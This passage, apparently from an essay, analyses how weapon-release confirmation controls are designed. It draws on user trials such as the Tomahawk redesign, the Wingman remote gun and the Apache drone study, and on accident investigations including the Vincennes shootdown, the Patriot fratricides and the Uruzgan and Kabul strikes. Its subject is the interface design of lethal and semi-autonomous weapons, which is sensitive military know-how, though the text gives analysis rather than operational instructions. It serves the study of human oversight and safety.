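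People do not always dismiss warnings out of habit. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, recorded more than 25 million security warnings in web browsers. Users clicked through about 70% of one browser's warnings about insecure connections, but only a tenth to a quarter of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. The design and meaning of a warning therefore seem to matter. Operators are less likely to take a release prompt seriously than a warning about malicious software, because the prompt appears for every target, valid or not. A second prompt can guard against slips, but after a few hundred targets it is unlikely to make an operator reconsider.

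Asking operators to justify their decisions has better support. Cummings describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people flying a computer simulation had to justify their strategies and results. They made fewer errors of omission and commission, and performed better overall. The improvement seems to have come from expecting to answer for the decision. A menu with "hostile vehicle" as its first option would not reproduce that, because operators would soon choose the first option every time. A spoken description of what the operator can see, which a superior may later compare with the recording, would come closer.

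Adding another person is a less reliable way to increase accountability. People in groups tend to feel less responsible for the outcome, an effect known as social loafing, so Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. Social loafing is another reason, besides the gunner's trust in the commander's order, not to assume that requiring two people to confirm a release is safer than requiring one.

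Each of these steps takes time. A five-second lock adds nearly 17 minutes to a list of 200 targets, and a 30-second spoken justification adds an hour and 40 minutes. A crew under attack may not have five seconds. The extra step can also reduce checking if it takes up time the operator would have spent looking at the feed. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed more conflicts when they were rushed. Accounts of hurried approvals in recent wars suggest that commanders may not tolerate much delay even when the operator is not under attack.

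The published experiments probably understate how quickly a confirmation step becomes routine. Holbrook's participants made 12 decisions and the West Point cadets made ten. The students in the 2025 transparency study made 150, but the software showed them after each one whether they had been right. None of these studies tested anything like an operator's thousandth confirmation, made without knowing how the earlier ones turned out.

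Asking for more only in doubtful cases can limit both the time taken and the habit. Suppose that the software marks 40 of the 200 targets as uncertain, including 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Requiring a spoken justification for those 40 would take 20 minutes instead of 100, and the request would remain unusual enough to attract attention. The other eight wrong targets, which the software did not mark as uncertain, would go through on an ordinary press, and the operator might take the absence of a request as a sign that they were safe to approve.

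## What subject-matter experts and user trials contribute

A subject-matter expert is a current or former operator, trainer or commander whose knowledge of the work informs a design. Experienced operators have made the hundreds of confirmations that laboratory experiments leave out. They know what a crew does between targets, which checks people drop when busy, and what their hands are doing when the order to fire comes.

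Designers who work without subject-matter experts can get basic things wrong. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RPA Cockpit, Mental Overhaul* quotes Mica Endsley, then the US Air Force's outgoing chief scientist, who said the control stations for Predator and Reaper drones were "designed by engineers for engineers". The displays were hard to read, and their awkward positions made operators hunt for information. Endsley gave this as one reason the drones had six times the accident rate of crewed aircraft, though the two also differ in ways unrelated to displays.

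### The Tomahawk redesign, from interviews to prototypes

Between 2004 and 2010, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory helped the US Navy redesign the screens that sailors use to prepare and launch Tomahawk cruise missiles. Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick describe the process in *User-Centered Design* (2012). The Navy had judged the old interface suitable and effective, but it had become less intuitive as the system gained functions, and it no longer fully matched the order in which operators worked.

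The laboratory's specialists began by interviewing dozens of serving sailors and several trainers, on ships and in training facilities. Interviewers have to learn the users' vocabulary and equipment beforehand, or they will misunderstand the answers. The team then turned its notes into explicit requirements. For instance, if sailors had said that they always look up the same fact before a launch, the requirement might be to show that fact at that step.

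The team then did a task analysis, starting from the overall goal of delivering the right weapon to a target at a set time and with a set accuracy. They divided this goal into functions, such as responding to failures and keeping positive control of the weapons, and divided the functions into tasks and subtasks. For each subtask, they recorded in a workflow what starts it, who is responsible, what information that person needs, what the subtask produces and what the automation does. They did not specify any screens at this stage. This order would suit release confirmation well, because designers would have to settle what the operator must know before they decide where the button goes.

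The first prototype was a drawing on a whiteboard, which became a paper sketch and then a slide presentation for operators to review. A second version had more detail and some movement, and a third let operators carry out a limited range of tasks. The designers revised the interface after each round. They also benchmarked the existing system, because the only way to show that a new version is better is to test both on the same tasks with the same measures. Suitable measures include speed, accuracy and workload questionnaires.

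A sketch is enough to find a confusing label, but discovering that the hand holding the joystick can't reach a switch takes a working grip and something to aim at.

Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick report that preliminary tests showed lower workload, better situational awareness, more missiles launched on time, fewer errors and less need for help. They give no figures, and they worked for the laboratory whose work they describe. They also list as a benefit that users who helped with the design became its advocates and made other sailors more willing to accept it. This helps a navy introduce new equipment, but it makes the users' approval weaker evidence that the equipment is good. Counts of errors and late launches are less likely to be biased by the users' involvement.

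### Knowledge and habit

Experts know existing systems well, but Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick warn that they are often biased towards the original designs and procedures, which can stifle new ideas. In the interviews, a senior chief petty officer with 20 years' experience of Tomahawk had very different opinions from a sailor who had just graduated from the Navy's technical school. The team considered the chief's knowledge invaluable but designed for the simplest understanding that all the operators shared. They expected this to reduce mental workload and training time.

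Designing for the novice is a sensible default for workstation software, but it is less clearly right for a firing control. A novice may prefer a large, labelled on-screen button, while a veteran may work a switch by touch without looking away from the picture. A veteran who objects to moving that switch may have noticed a real disadvantage or may just be used to the old position. Measuring the veteran's performance after practice with both layouts might show which explanation is right, but asking more questions will not.

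Trainers are a useful check on both groups. They see where one class after another goes wrong, so one trainer's account may draw on far more people than one operator's. The parts of a system that are hardest to teach are also often the least intuitive and the most prone to error.

Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick also advise designers to look for themes that several people raise and not to let one extreme opinion determine the design. Some young sailors, for example, wanted an interface like the one on their games console, which the Navy's older computers could not run. This is good advice about preferences, but engineers should investigate a possible hazard even if only one person reports it, such as a gunner who says that the gun moved when he armed it.

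Experts can also correct assumptions that designers do not know they are making. *User interface design for military AR applications* (Livingston, Ai and colleagues, 2011) describes a headset that draws information over an infantry leader's view of a city. The researchers spent an hour with a reserve officer, a day with a recently retired combat officer and half a day with a panel of eight to ten serving infantry officers. The officers reminded them that a soldier's hands are often busy with other equipment. Specialists in military information told them not to count on having a precise model of the surroundings before the system started. This advice surprised the researchers and changed the design.

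Experts described what the system would have to cope with, but Livingston and colleagues tested 14 research and clerical staff from their own laboratory to find out which style of drawing led to the smallest errors in judging how far away a hidden object was. They reasoned that judging depth does not require military experience. This division of work seems fair, and a release control could be studied in much the same way. Trials with volunteers could measure how long a reach takes, and operators could explain what else the hand has to do.

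### The Wingman trial

The Army's Wingman programme had experts use working equipment. An engineering team had fitted a Humvee with a remotely operated gun, and a crew in a second Humvee controlled it. Two military crews were the first to operate the system, at Fort Benning, Georgia, from 22 to 26 October 2018.

One crew was made up of four Marines who taught combat skills, including machine-gun work, and had all deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The other was made up of four Army cavalry scouts from a brigade that runs training courses. In each crew, one person commanded, one operated a long-range scouting sensor, one drove the robotic vehicle and one controlled its gun. An engineer drove the command vehicle. The commander authorised each engagement and the gunner pulled the trigger.

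The crews had classroom lessons and practised in a simulator. On the range, they practised first without ammunition, then with blanks and live rounds. During live fire, the team blocked the robotic vehicle's wheels so that it could not move while loaded. Each run had seven engagements, and targets appeared for 50 seconds at a time. Schaefer and colleagues collected written comments, recorded the crews at work and held group discussions every day.

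### Arming and disarming between targets

The gunners' most useful complaint concerned the arming switch. To reach it, they had to use their second hand or let go of the joystick. They found this slow and frustrating because they had to do it repeatedly. Their standard practice was to disarm after every engagement, and even between targets within one engagement, rather than arm the gun once at the start of a run.

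The developers had not considered that crews would work this way. They had provided an arming switch, as safety guidance requires, and apparently assumed the gunner would leave it on. A drawing of the grip would not have revealed the mistake, because the problem was how often the gunner used the switch. Simulator training could not reveal it either, because the real grip was unavailable and the gunners learned on a gamepad with different buttons.

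The habit also exposed a conflict between two safety measures. The grip had a palm switch that the gunner squeezed to move the gun. Squeezing it while the gun was disarmed put the weapon station into a "surveillance mode" that raised the barrel and kept the camera at the same elevation. The developers intended this, presumably so that an operator could look around without pointing a gun at everything in view. But when a gunner kept switching between armed and disarmed, the gun and camera moved and the picture jumped. He could lose his bearings and had to steer back to where he had been looking.

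Disarming between targets and raising the barrel of a disarmed gun are both sound precautions, but together they could take the target off the gunner's screen just as the gunner prepared to fire. A layout that puts the trigger under the operator's finger, next to a good video feed, can therefore still fail because of what happens when the operator reaches for a different switch.

The engineers dealt with the jump by disabling surveillance mode on the vehicle. This kept the picture steadier but also removed whatever protection the raised barrel had given. Schaefer and colleagues do not report moving the arming switch.

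More serious faults occurred in the live runs on 25 October. In the soldiers' run, the gun jumped up on the gunner's screen three times while he was pulling the trigger, and a shot at too high an angle led to a ceasefire. In the Marines' run, the gun went on firing after the gunner released the "safety" switch. Schaefer and colleagues list these as technical errors without explaining them, and they may have been unrelated to surveillance mode. The last fault matters for any design in which letting go of a control is supposed to withdraw permission to fire, because the gun may still fire after the operator lets go correctly.

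### What the crews said about the screens

The crews thought the sensor pictures were too small. Some of the screen was wasted space, and the developers began looking at ways to resize the video. The commander, who authorised the shot, wanted to adjust the contrast of the picture, but the software allowed only the sensor's main operator, who carried out the shot, to do that.

The gunner asked to switch between thermal and other cameras. The gun's sight had no daylight camera, and the engineers had told him to open only two of the available feeds because the others might cause faults. He also wanted a second, wide-view camera for scanning between engagements. During the runs, pictures froze, became choppy or broke into large pixels, and one feed blurred completely at full zoom. Picture problems this severe matter more than where the confirmation control sits.

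The crews liked seeing the gunner's and the scout's pictures at the same time, which fits the earlier experiments in which infantry soldiers did better with two feeds. They also liked the height of the screens, because they could look over them and through the windscreen. Nobody reported having too much information, and several requests were for more.

Two comments concerned the steps before release. The commander's list of threats changed order during an engagement as new targets arrived, and he asked for a list that kept its order. On a touchscreen, a moving list could lead someone to select the wrong object because it had moved under their finger. Schaefer and colleagues reply that the software could already sort the list in several ways and add new targets at either end, and that adding them at the bottom would leave the others in place.

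The other comment was that the commander had to go through several menus and button presses to mark an object as friendly or hostile. The crews wanted the scout to be able to do it too. Firing took one pull of the trigger. If marking a target is much harder than shooting at it, a hurried crew may agree aloud on what the target is and leave the display unmarked. Anyone else relying on the shared map will then not know what the crew decided.

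### Trust and scores

Several crew members said that losing the link to the robotic vehicle had damaged their trust in it, and users felt unsafe with the weapon because it was unreliable. Their distrust was reasonable, since the gun misfired, jumped and sometimes did not respond to its controls. Because their low trust accurately reflected these faults, raising it through training alone would have been dangerous, even though designers often treat low trust as an obstacle to getting soldiers to use a system.

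The crews' scores give some context for their comments. Each run was scored out of 700, and the number in brackets is how many of the seven engagements met the qualifying standard.

| Date and type of run | Soldiers | Marines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 October, no ammunition | 519 (4) | 477 (3) |
| 23 October, live | 306 (3) | 178 (2) |
| 24 October, blanks | 655 (7) | 543 (5) |
| 24 October, no ammunition, two runs | 672 (7) and 683 (7) | 516 (4) and 601 (6) |
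| 25 October, no ammunition | 677 (7) | 579 (6) |
| 25 October, live | 563 (4) | 327 (2) |

Both crews improved with practice but did worse with live ammunition. On the last day, the soldiers scored 114 points lower with live rounds than without them, and the Marines scored 252 points lower. Live firing brought misfires and errors in measuring range. Scoring well was probably also easier in the runs without live rounds, because the commander decided when a target counted as hit. A trial without live firing would have given a much better impression of the system.

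These scores cannot show how much the arming switch mattered, because so many other things went wrong at the same time. The trial also left out much of what would make Wingman semi-autonomous. The gunners aimed by hand throughout, because the function that automatically turned the gun towards a reported target gave inaccurate elevations on the real vehicle. They had used it in the simulator, where it worked, and both crews asked for that version. But they had no chance to find out whether they would check targets as carefully when the gun turned by itself.

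### When pilots and observers disagree

Expert users do not always notice how hard they are working. Durbin and Hicks (2009), in *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment*, tested whether the crew of an Apache attack helicopter could also control a drone. Ten Army pilots flew missions in a simulator after two days of training. The gunner in the front seat steered the drone's camera and could use it to find and engage targets, while the pilot behind him flew the helicopter.

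After each mission, the crew rated their workload on a scale from 1 to 10, based on how much capacity they had left for other tasks. Two observers, each a pilot with more than 3,000 flying hours, watched copies of the cockpit displays and listened to the radio, then gave their own ratings.

| | Crew's own rating | Observers' rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gunner | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Pilot | 2.9 | 4.3 |

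The Army wanted ratings of no more than 5 and would accept up to 6. The design met the stricter limit easily on the gunners' own ratings, but only just met it on the observers' ratings. Durbin and Hicks note that observers in earlier tests also tended to give higher ratings than crews. They suggest this is because observers can see where every vehicle is and notice mistakes the crew miss, but say the difference needs more study.

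Observers noted that in one mission, the gunner began by checking the weapons page on his display before engaging, but later decided the check was unnecessary and stopped making it. He would have had little reason to report this as a problem, since from his point of view he had saved a step. One of the pilots' suggestions was that the display itself show which weapon was active. With that information beside the drone video, a gunner could see it at a glance and would have less reason to skip the check.

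Crews also fired missiles when the helicopter and drone were outside the permitted positions for a shot, and in several cases flew close to or over the targets. One gunner had trouble telling what state his weapon was in during an engagement. Yet the observers rated all ten missions successful, because the crews had achieved most or all of their objectives and had not crashed or been shot down. An expert's rating of a mission as successful is therefore not evidence that each release was sound, unless the researchers ask about each release.

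### What the eye tracker and switch logs added

The gunners spent 49% of their time looking at the drone video on the right-hand display, 19% at the map on the left, 14% at the display for the helicopter's own sight and 6% out of the window. On the single comparison mission without a drone, the gunner spent 78% of the time looking at the sight display and 2% looking out of the window. Most gunners thought that controlling the drone kept their eyes inside the cockpit more than usual. The comparison mission does not support this, but one mission is not enough to prove them wrong.

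Durbin and Hicks also asked the gunners whether controlling the drone would be quicker and easier with its video on the sight display instead of the right-hand one, and 80% said no. The argument for moving the video was that the gunner's head was constantly turned to the right. The preference is clear, but the group was tiny, nobody tested the alternative, and the gunners had just spent several missions learning to look right.

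Pilots also complained about the hand grips. The switch that changed the drone camera's zoom was on the right grip, just above the small thumb control that kept the camera on the target, so a gunner following a moving vehicle had to interrupt his tracking to zoom in. Pilots asked for the zoom switch to move to the left grip, so that one hand could track while the other zoomed. One comment was that practice largely solved the problem. The Wingman gunners also had to do two things with one hand at nearly the same moment.

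The simulator recorded every switch action, and gunners averaged 609 per mission. They moved the weapon trigger for about nine seconds in total and the thumb control for more than 16 minutes. Firing is a very small part of what the hands do, and the best place for a release control depends on where the other tasks leave the fingers. Gunners would be unlikely to report these proportions in an interview, because people remember the shots better than the steering.

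### What soldiers and pilots ask for

*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) presents answers the US Army gathered from soldiers at demonstrations, exercises and live-fire events between December 2023 and September 2024. In one questionnaire, 88 soldiers gave free-text advice to engineers developing fully autonomous weapons. They most often asked for weapons that were simple to use and reliable and did not slow the unit down. One soldier advised the engineers to "make sure the thing doesn't kill me". Soldiers also wanted a kill switch, a display of the system's status, and control over lethality that was not burdensome.

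"Not burdensome" could mean that soldiers object to any extra step before firing, or only to badly designed ones. The Wingman crews disarmed more often than the engineers had expected, and they complained about the switch, not the precaution. This suggests that soldiers may accept a safety step that fits their own procedure if they can carry it out without losing the target. But this interpretation is based on only two crews, and the survey covered different soldiers and different weapons.

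The soldiers preferred joysticks and console-style controllers and were sceptical of voice commands in the noise and confusion of battle. They also wanted a single platform for flying, targeting and firing, which is convenient but in tension with the Pentagon's safety advice to keep firing controls apart from others. One controller can satisfy both if it has a distinct trigger used only for firing. Mezzacappa reports the main themes but not how many soldiers raised each one, so it is unclear how widely they shared these preferences.

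In another Army questionnaire, 22 soldiers gave the percentage confidence an AI would need before they would act on its report about a person, a four-legged robot or a vehicle. Designers can learn from such answers what soldiers consider acceptable, but not what the same soldiers would do under fire with a screen showing 85%.

German military pilots have expressed a similar wish to keep control without much effort. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) describes work at the German Aerospace Center on a display for a fighter pilot who leads several drones. An AI system monitors the mission and proposes new plans if something goes wrong, and the pilot chooses or adapts one. The researchers interviewed German Air Force pilots, observed training courses and analysed the task with the pilots. They then drew a mock-up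 and reviewed it in a workshop.

The pilots liked the general layout but wanted more information on the map and less detail about risk. They disliked a text schedule of the drones' tasks and asked for something closer to a map. They wanted the drones to fly as autonomously as possible within general limits that the pilots set, such as keeping half the drones within a certain distance. The display is for mission planning, not weapons release, and a formal test in a flight simulator is still to come. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues do not say how many pilots took part.

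Setting general limits is a sensible way to manage flight paths. If designers applied the same preference to attacks, a pilot might approve a plan containing several attacks at once, and each target would get less attention than if the pilot confirmed it separately. The pilots did not ask for that, but someone could later cite their request for autonomy in flying as evidence that operators want it for weapons release too.

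Experts can also advise on the rules around a weapon. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) drew on surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 people. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research results service, they included military, technical, legal, political-ethical and civil society experts. The project defines human agency as the ability to understand and foresee what a system will do, decide in time, and act in a way that affects its use. Its recommendations include constant feedback between the people involved at different stages of a system's life. Wingman shows why this is needed, since the developers learned about the disarming habit only after they had built the grip. The participants also reviewed drafts of the toolkit, so their agreement with the final text does not independently confirm it.

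### Small samples and rare errors

A small trial will usually find problems that affect nearly everyone. If a switch is out of reach for all gunners, two gunners are enough to discover it. If only one gunner in five has trouble with it, perhaps because of hand size, the chance that a trial includes at least one such gunner is 36% with two gunners and 89% with ten. Usability trials with a handful of experts are worth running early, but a lack of complaints from two people is weak evidence that the design has no problems.

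Accidental firing is much harder to find in user trials. The two Wingman crews together went through 98 engagements, including those where they did not fire. If a layout caused an accidental shot once in every 1,000 engagements, the chance of seeing at least one in 98 would be about 9%, but a force that used the weapon for years would see many. Running more engagements in a simulator can help, provided the simulator has the real grip and the crews follow their real procedures.

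Choosing experts for their experience also narrows the sample. The Wingman crews were instructors and trained scouts, who were probably better than average at gunnery and stricter about disarming the weapon between targets. A tired conscript with a week's training may leave it armed, and a layout that suits instructors may not guard against that mistake. Including recent trainees, as the Tomahawk team did, reduces this problem.

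The crews' comments would also improve the design of an experiment comparing placements of the firing control, which nobody appears to have published. An experimenter without military advice might keep the weapon armed throughout, and a trigger on the grip would probably do well. But if operators had to disarm between targets, as the Wingman gunners did, a grip with an awkward arming switch might do worse than a button beside the video. The experiment should therefore include disarming and re-arming, and record whether the operator still has the target in view afterwards.

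## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators start from an error that has already happened, which may be a rare one that user trials can easily miss. If the weapon system kept recordings, investigators can sometimes establish what was on the screens, what people told each other and which buttons they pressed. They have examined four American cases in some detail: the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot missile attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003, and air strikes on civilians in Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021.

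### The airliner that seemed to dive

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the last seven minutes from the ship's data tapes.

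| Time (GMT) | The aircraft, according to the tapes | The crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | Takes off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, 47 miles away | Label it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | Climbs past 6,000 feet, sending a civilian code | Report a military code and relabel it an F-14 |
| 06:51 | Climbs past 7,000 feet | Announce that they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
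| 06:52 | Passes 20 miles at 9,000 to 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53:45 | About 15 miles away, above 11,000 feet and climbing | Begin to report that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Less than 12 miles away, above 12,000 feet and climbing | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles away at 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |

The captain, Will Rogers, saw the aircraft only as a symbol on one of four large screens, which could show its course, speed and position but not its current altitude. The altitude appeared only in a small text read-out on the operators' consoles. Rogers was busy with the gunboats, so he left the read-outs to specialists and relied on an adviser who sat beside him. When he turned the key to confirm the attack, he believed the target was a diving fighter, but his only evidence of the dive was what people had told him.

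A petty officer who was following the aircraft reported the descent, and the adviser passed it on. Both had the correct altitude on their consoles. Navy medical specialists thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the petty officer to misread the data as showing one. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The petty officer might have called out only the range, which others heard as altitude, or he might have mixed up the two figures.

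The officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the adviser's last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked. But Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that the captain and his assistants would not have to look back and forth between displays.

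That change would have given Rogers a chance to catch the false report. He might still have missed it, because he was concentrating on the gunboats and his adviser, who had the figure directly in front of him, did not check it.

### Two ways to look up the wrong aircraft

The mistaken identification was more clearly linked to the design of the controls. Warships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query, which the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An operator on the Vincennes selected the airliner on his display as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved with it, but the area his equipment queried stayed near the airport because he had to move it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered, and the operator mistook its code for the airliner's. Fogarty recommended making the query area follow the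 selected aircraft automatically.

A reused number may also have caused confusion. The ship's system first gave the airliner the number 4474, then changed it to 4131, the number already assigned by a nearby frigate, USS Sides. It then used 4474 for a US Navy jet. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about 4474 and was correctly told that it was descending at 450 knots, but the answer described the jet, not the airliner. The tapes partly support this account. One console on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, when the jet was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots.

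A critique published by the U.S. Naval Institute objects that Rogers had decided to shoot before the old number reappeared on his ship's screens. But he then held fire at 20 miles and had to decide again, so a wrong answer about 4474 could still have influenced his second decision. Anyone who selects or confirms a target by number faces the same risk if the system reuses numbers within minutes.

The crew also had warnings that did not depend on any display. An officer stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft was "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the Sides, Captain David Carlson was following the same aircraft and judged it no threat, because it was slow, climbing and emitting no radar signals, and because no F-14 had attacked a ship before. He kept this to himself, assuming that the crew of the more advanced cruiser had information he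 lacked.

The investigation concluded that the crew was adequately trained and found no negligence, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* pointed out that a year of training, including simulated combat, had not exposed the sailors to the pressure of a real fight. Rogers learned of the possible air threat about four minutes before he decided to fire. The U.S. Naval Institute article argues that he had created some of this time pressure by pursuing the gunboats at top speed for half an hour, and that the boats turned towards him only after he had permission to fire on them. If so, a better display would have solved only part of the problem.

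### The wrong keys

The button log partly supports a popular account of the shootdown, in which an officer kept pressing the wrong keys while trying to release the missiles. The officer coordinating the ship's air defences had to authorise the engagement at his console before a supervisor could assign a radar to guide the missile. When the console prompted the officer to "SELECT WEAPON", he should have pressed "STANDARD MISSILE", but he pressed "ENGAGE" four times and "ASSIGN" once. Meanwhile, the supervisor requested a radar 23 times using the correct button, but the system rejected each request because the officer had not completed his steps.

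All of these failed presses came before Rogers turned the firing key. The officer found the right button three seconds later. The supervisor got his radar, checked the order with the officer aloud and pressed "FIRING AUTHORIZE" 14 seconds after Rogers turned the key. The first missile launched three seconds after that. The wrong presses may have delayed the launch by a few seconds, but they did not cause it.

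The wording probably contributed to the problem, because the prompt referred to a step while the button's label referred to a missile. The officer was also inexperienced and had qualified only through on-the-job training. But the interlock worked as a safety engineer would want, blocking further progress until the steps were complete.

Every step in the release concerned the order to fire, and none required any of the three people involved to compare the reported descent with the altitude on the consoles. They had enough time to do so in the 17 seconds between the turn of the key and the launch. An altitude read-out beside the key might have helped Rogers, especially if he had been required to say the aircraft's height aloud before turning the key. Moving the key closer to the large screen would not have helped, because that screen did not show altitude.

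### Patriot crews and a screen of icons

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three men aboard. The first was a British Tornado with a crew of two, returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The second was a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White on 2 April. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that appeared to be an enemy one.

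The crews had no video to check. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, so an operator could study the screen carefully and still not see that a conclusion was wrong. The British accident summary says the operators in the Tornado case had about one minute.

The transponder exchange that should have marked the Tornado as friendly failed before the crew had to decide anything. The Register (2004) reports that a British defence minister attributed the accident to this failure and to inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them. The Defense Science Board notes that the identification system had performed just as poorly in many exercises, and the Board could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

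Poor communication and training made the problem worse. A battery had weak links to other air defence units and sometimes to its own headquarters. According to Army briefing slides quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking all the aircraft around them.

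The operators also had reason to doubt the icons. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a battery, as saying that crews' screens showed incoming missiles that did not exist and marked friendly aircraft as missiles. Yet the army had trained the operators to trust the software and leave most of the work to it, which amounts to teaching automation bias. The Defense Science Board accepts that a heavy missile attack would require this reliance on automation, but Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

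With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate matters. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), 41,000 flights would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen would be friendly aircraft, so an operator could not safely treat the icon as proof.

Putting the engage button beside the icon would have placed it closer to incorrect information. The board recommends giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. An extra confirmation would probably help only if the operator had another source of information, such as the object's track over the previous minute or a working line to headquarters. This conclusion is tentative because the board often had too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

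### Uruzgan and the person without the video

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing as many as 23 civilians. A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Its crew in Nevada and a team of analysts in Florida watched the video. The officer who authorised the attack was on the ground with a special forces team and depended on what the drone's crew told him.

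Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the Army, found that this officer did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. The vehicles were about 12 kilometres from the officer's team and driving away from it. The analysts had reported seeing children, but the crew doubted this, and the ground team was told they were adolescents. McHale called the crew's reporting inaccurate and unprofessional, and concluded that they had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force.

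The poor picture was part of the problem, since people could argue over whether a shape was a child or a rifle. But the crew resolved these doubts in favor of what they expected, then reported their conclusion without mentioning the doubts. The helicopter crews held the triggers and had arrived only for the attack. They could have carried out the same order in the same way if the triggers had been somewhere else.

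With the video, the ground commander could have seen the evidence himself before deciding whether to give permission. He might still have misread the grainy figures, but if the analysts had been able to speak to him directly, he would at least have heard that others disagreed about them.

### Kabul and the two minutes before launch

A US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a Kabul courtyard on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The military had followed his car for about eight hours, believing he was preparing another attack.

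Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and told reporters that November that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch. He said the child was easy to miss unless a viewer was looking for one. He found no violation of the law and blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Ordinary behaviour, such as loading containers into a car, had looked suspicious to people who expected a bomb.

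The position of the control poorly explains why the team missed the child. In the earlier worked example, reaching for a distant button took the operator's eyes off the target for 1.31 seconds, and two minutes is about 90 times as long. A closer control might have helped if the child had first appeared while someone was reaching for the switch, but the child was visible while the team still had time to look.

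A separate search for civilians before the release would have been more useful, preferably done by someone who had not spent the day building the case against the driver. Said recommended stronger checks for civilians and a way to challenge a strike team's assumptions. A team expecting a bomb at the airport might feel it had no time for such a search, but in this case a minute would have been enough to replay the recent video.

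### A mistaken order in close combat

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, former Ranger platoon leader Ray Ramos (2026) describes an error that involved very little machinery. In August 2009, his platoon had been fighting in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, for 20 hours when radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet.

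He gave permission verbally, so there was no control to move. He was misled because all his sources agreed. If the snipers and machine-gunners knew about the intercepts, they may have been looking for an enemy in that direction, in which case their reports were not fully independent. Crowe had the same doubt about the Vincennes, where three other crew members supported the report of a descent.

Ramos concludes that machines should inform the decision to kill in ground combat but should not make it. He thinks software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. But he argues that software only computes, while a soldier in a ruined street has to judge intent, behaviour and context, such as whether a child crouching by the road is playing, injured or planting a bomb.

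His story is good evidence for the first part of this conclusion, since a warning about a contradiction might have made him wait. It is weaker evidence for the second, because human judgment failed. Ramos also allows that autonomous weapons may work in the air, which he considers orderly enough that targets are easy to tell apart. The Vincennes and Patriot cases cast doubt on that claim.

Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and keeps calm, which real people in combat don't do reliably. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. The Vincennes case partly supports him, because the ship's system had the aircraft's correct altitude and the crew reported the wrong one. But in the Patriot cases the software made the original mistake,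 and an operator could have corrected it only with better information than the icon supplied.

Fixing an interface after an accident can leave operators with less information for questioning the machine. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, points out that developers keep adjusting a display until operators agree with the answer the developers consider right. In her imagined example, testers distrust a correct target recommendation whenever something resembling a school bus is nearby, so the designers remove the misleading information. The operators then score better, but in a later engagement they might lack the information they need to notice a real bus. Adding altitude to the Vincennes's screen does not have this drawback, because it gives the captain another reason to refuse.

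### What the accident record leaves out

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the decisive clue easier to find than it was at the time. Said's team could replay the Kabul video knowing that children had died. On the Vincennes, the outcome seems to have affected the crew's memories as well. One crew member remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet when it was 6 miles away, but the tapes show it at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

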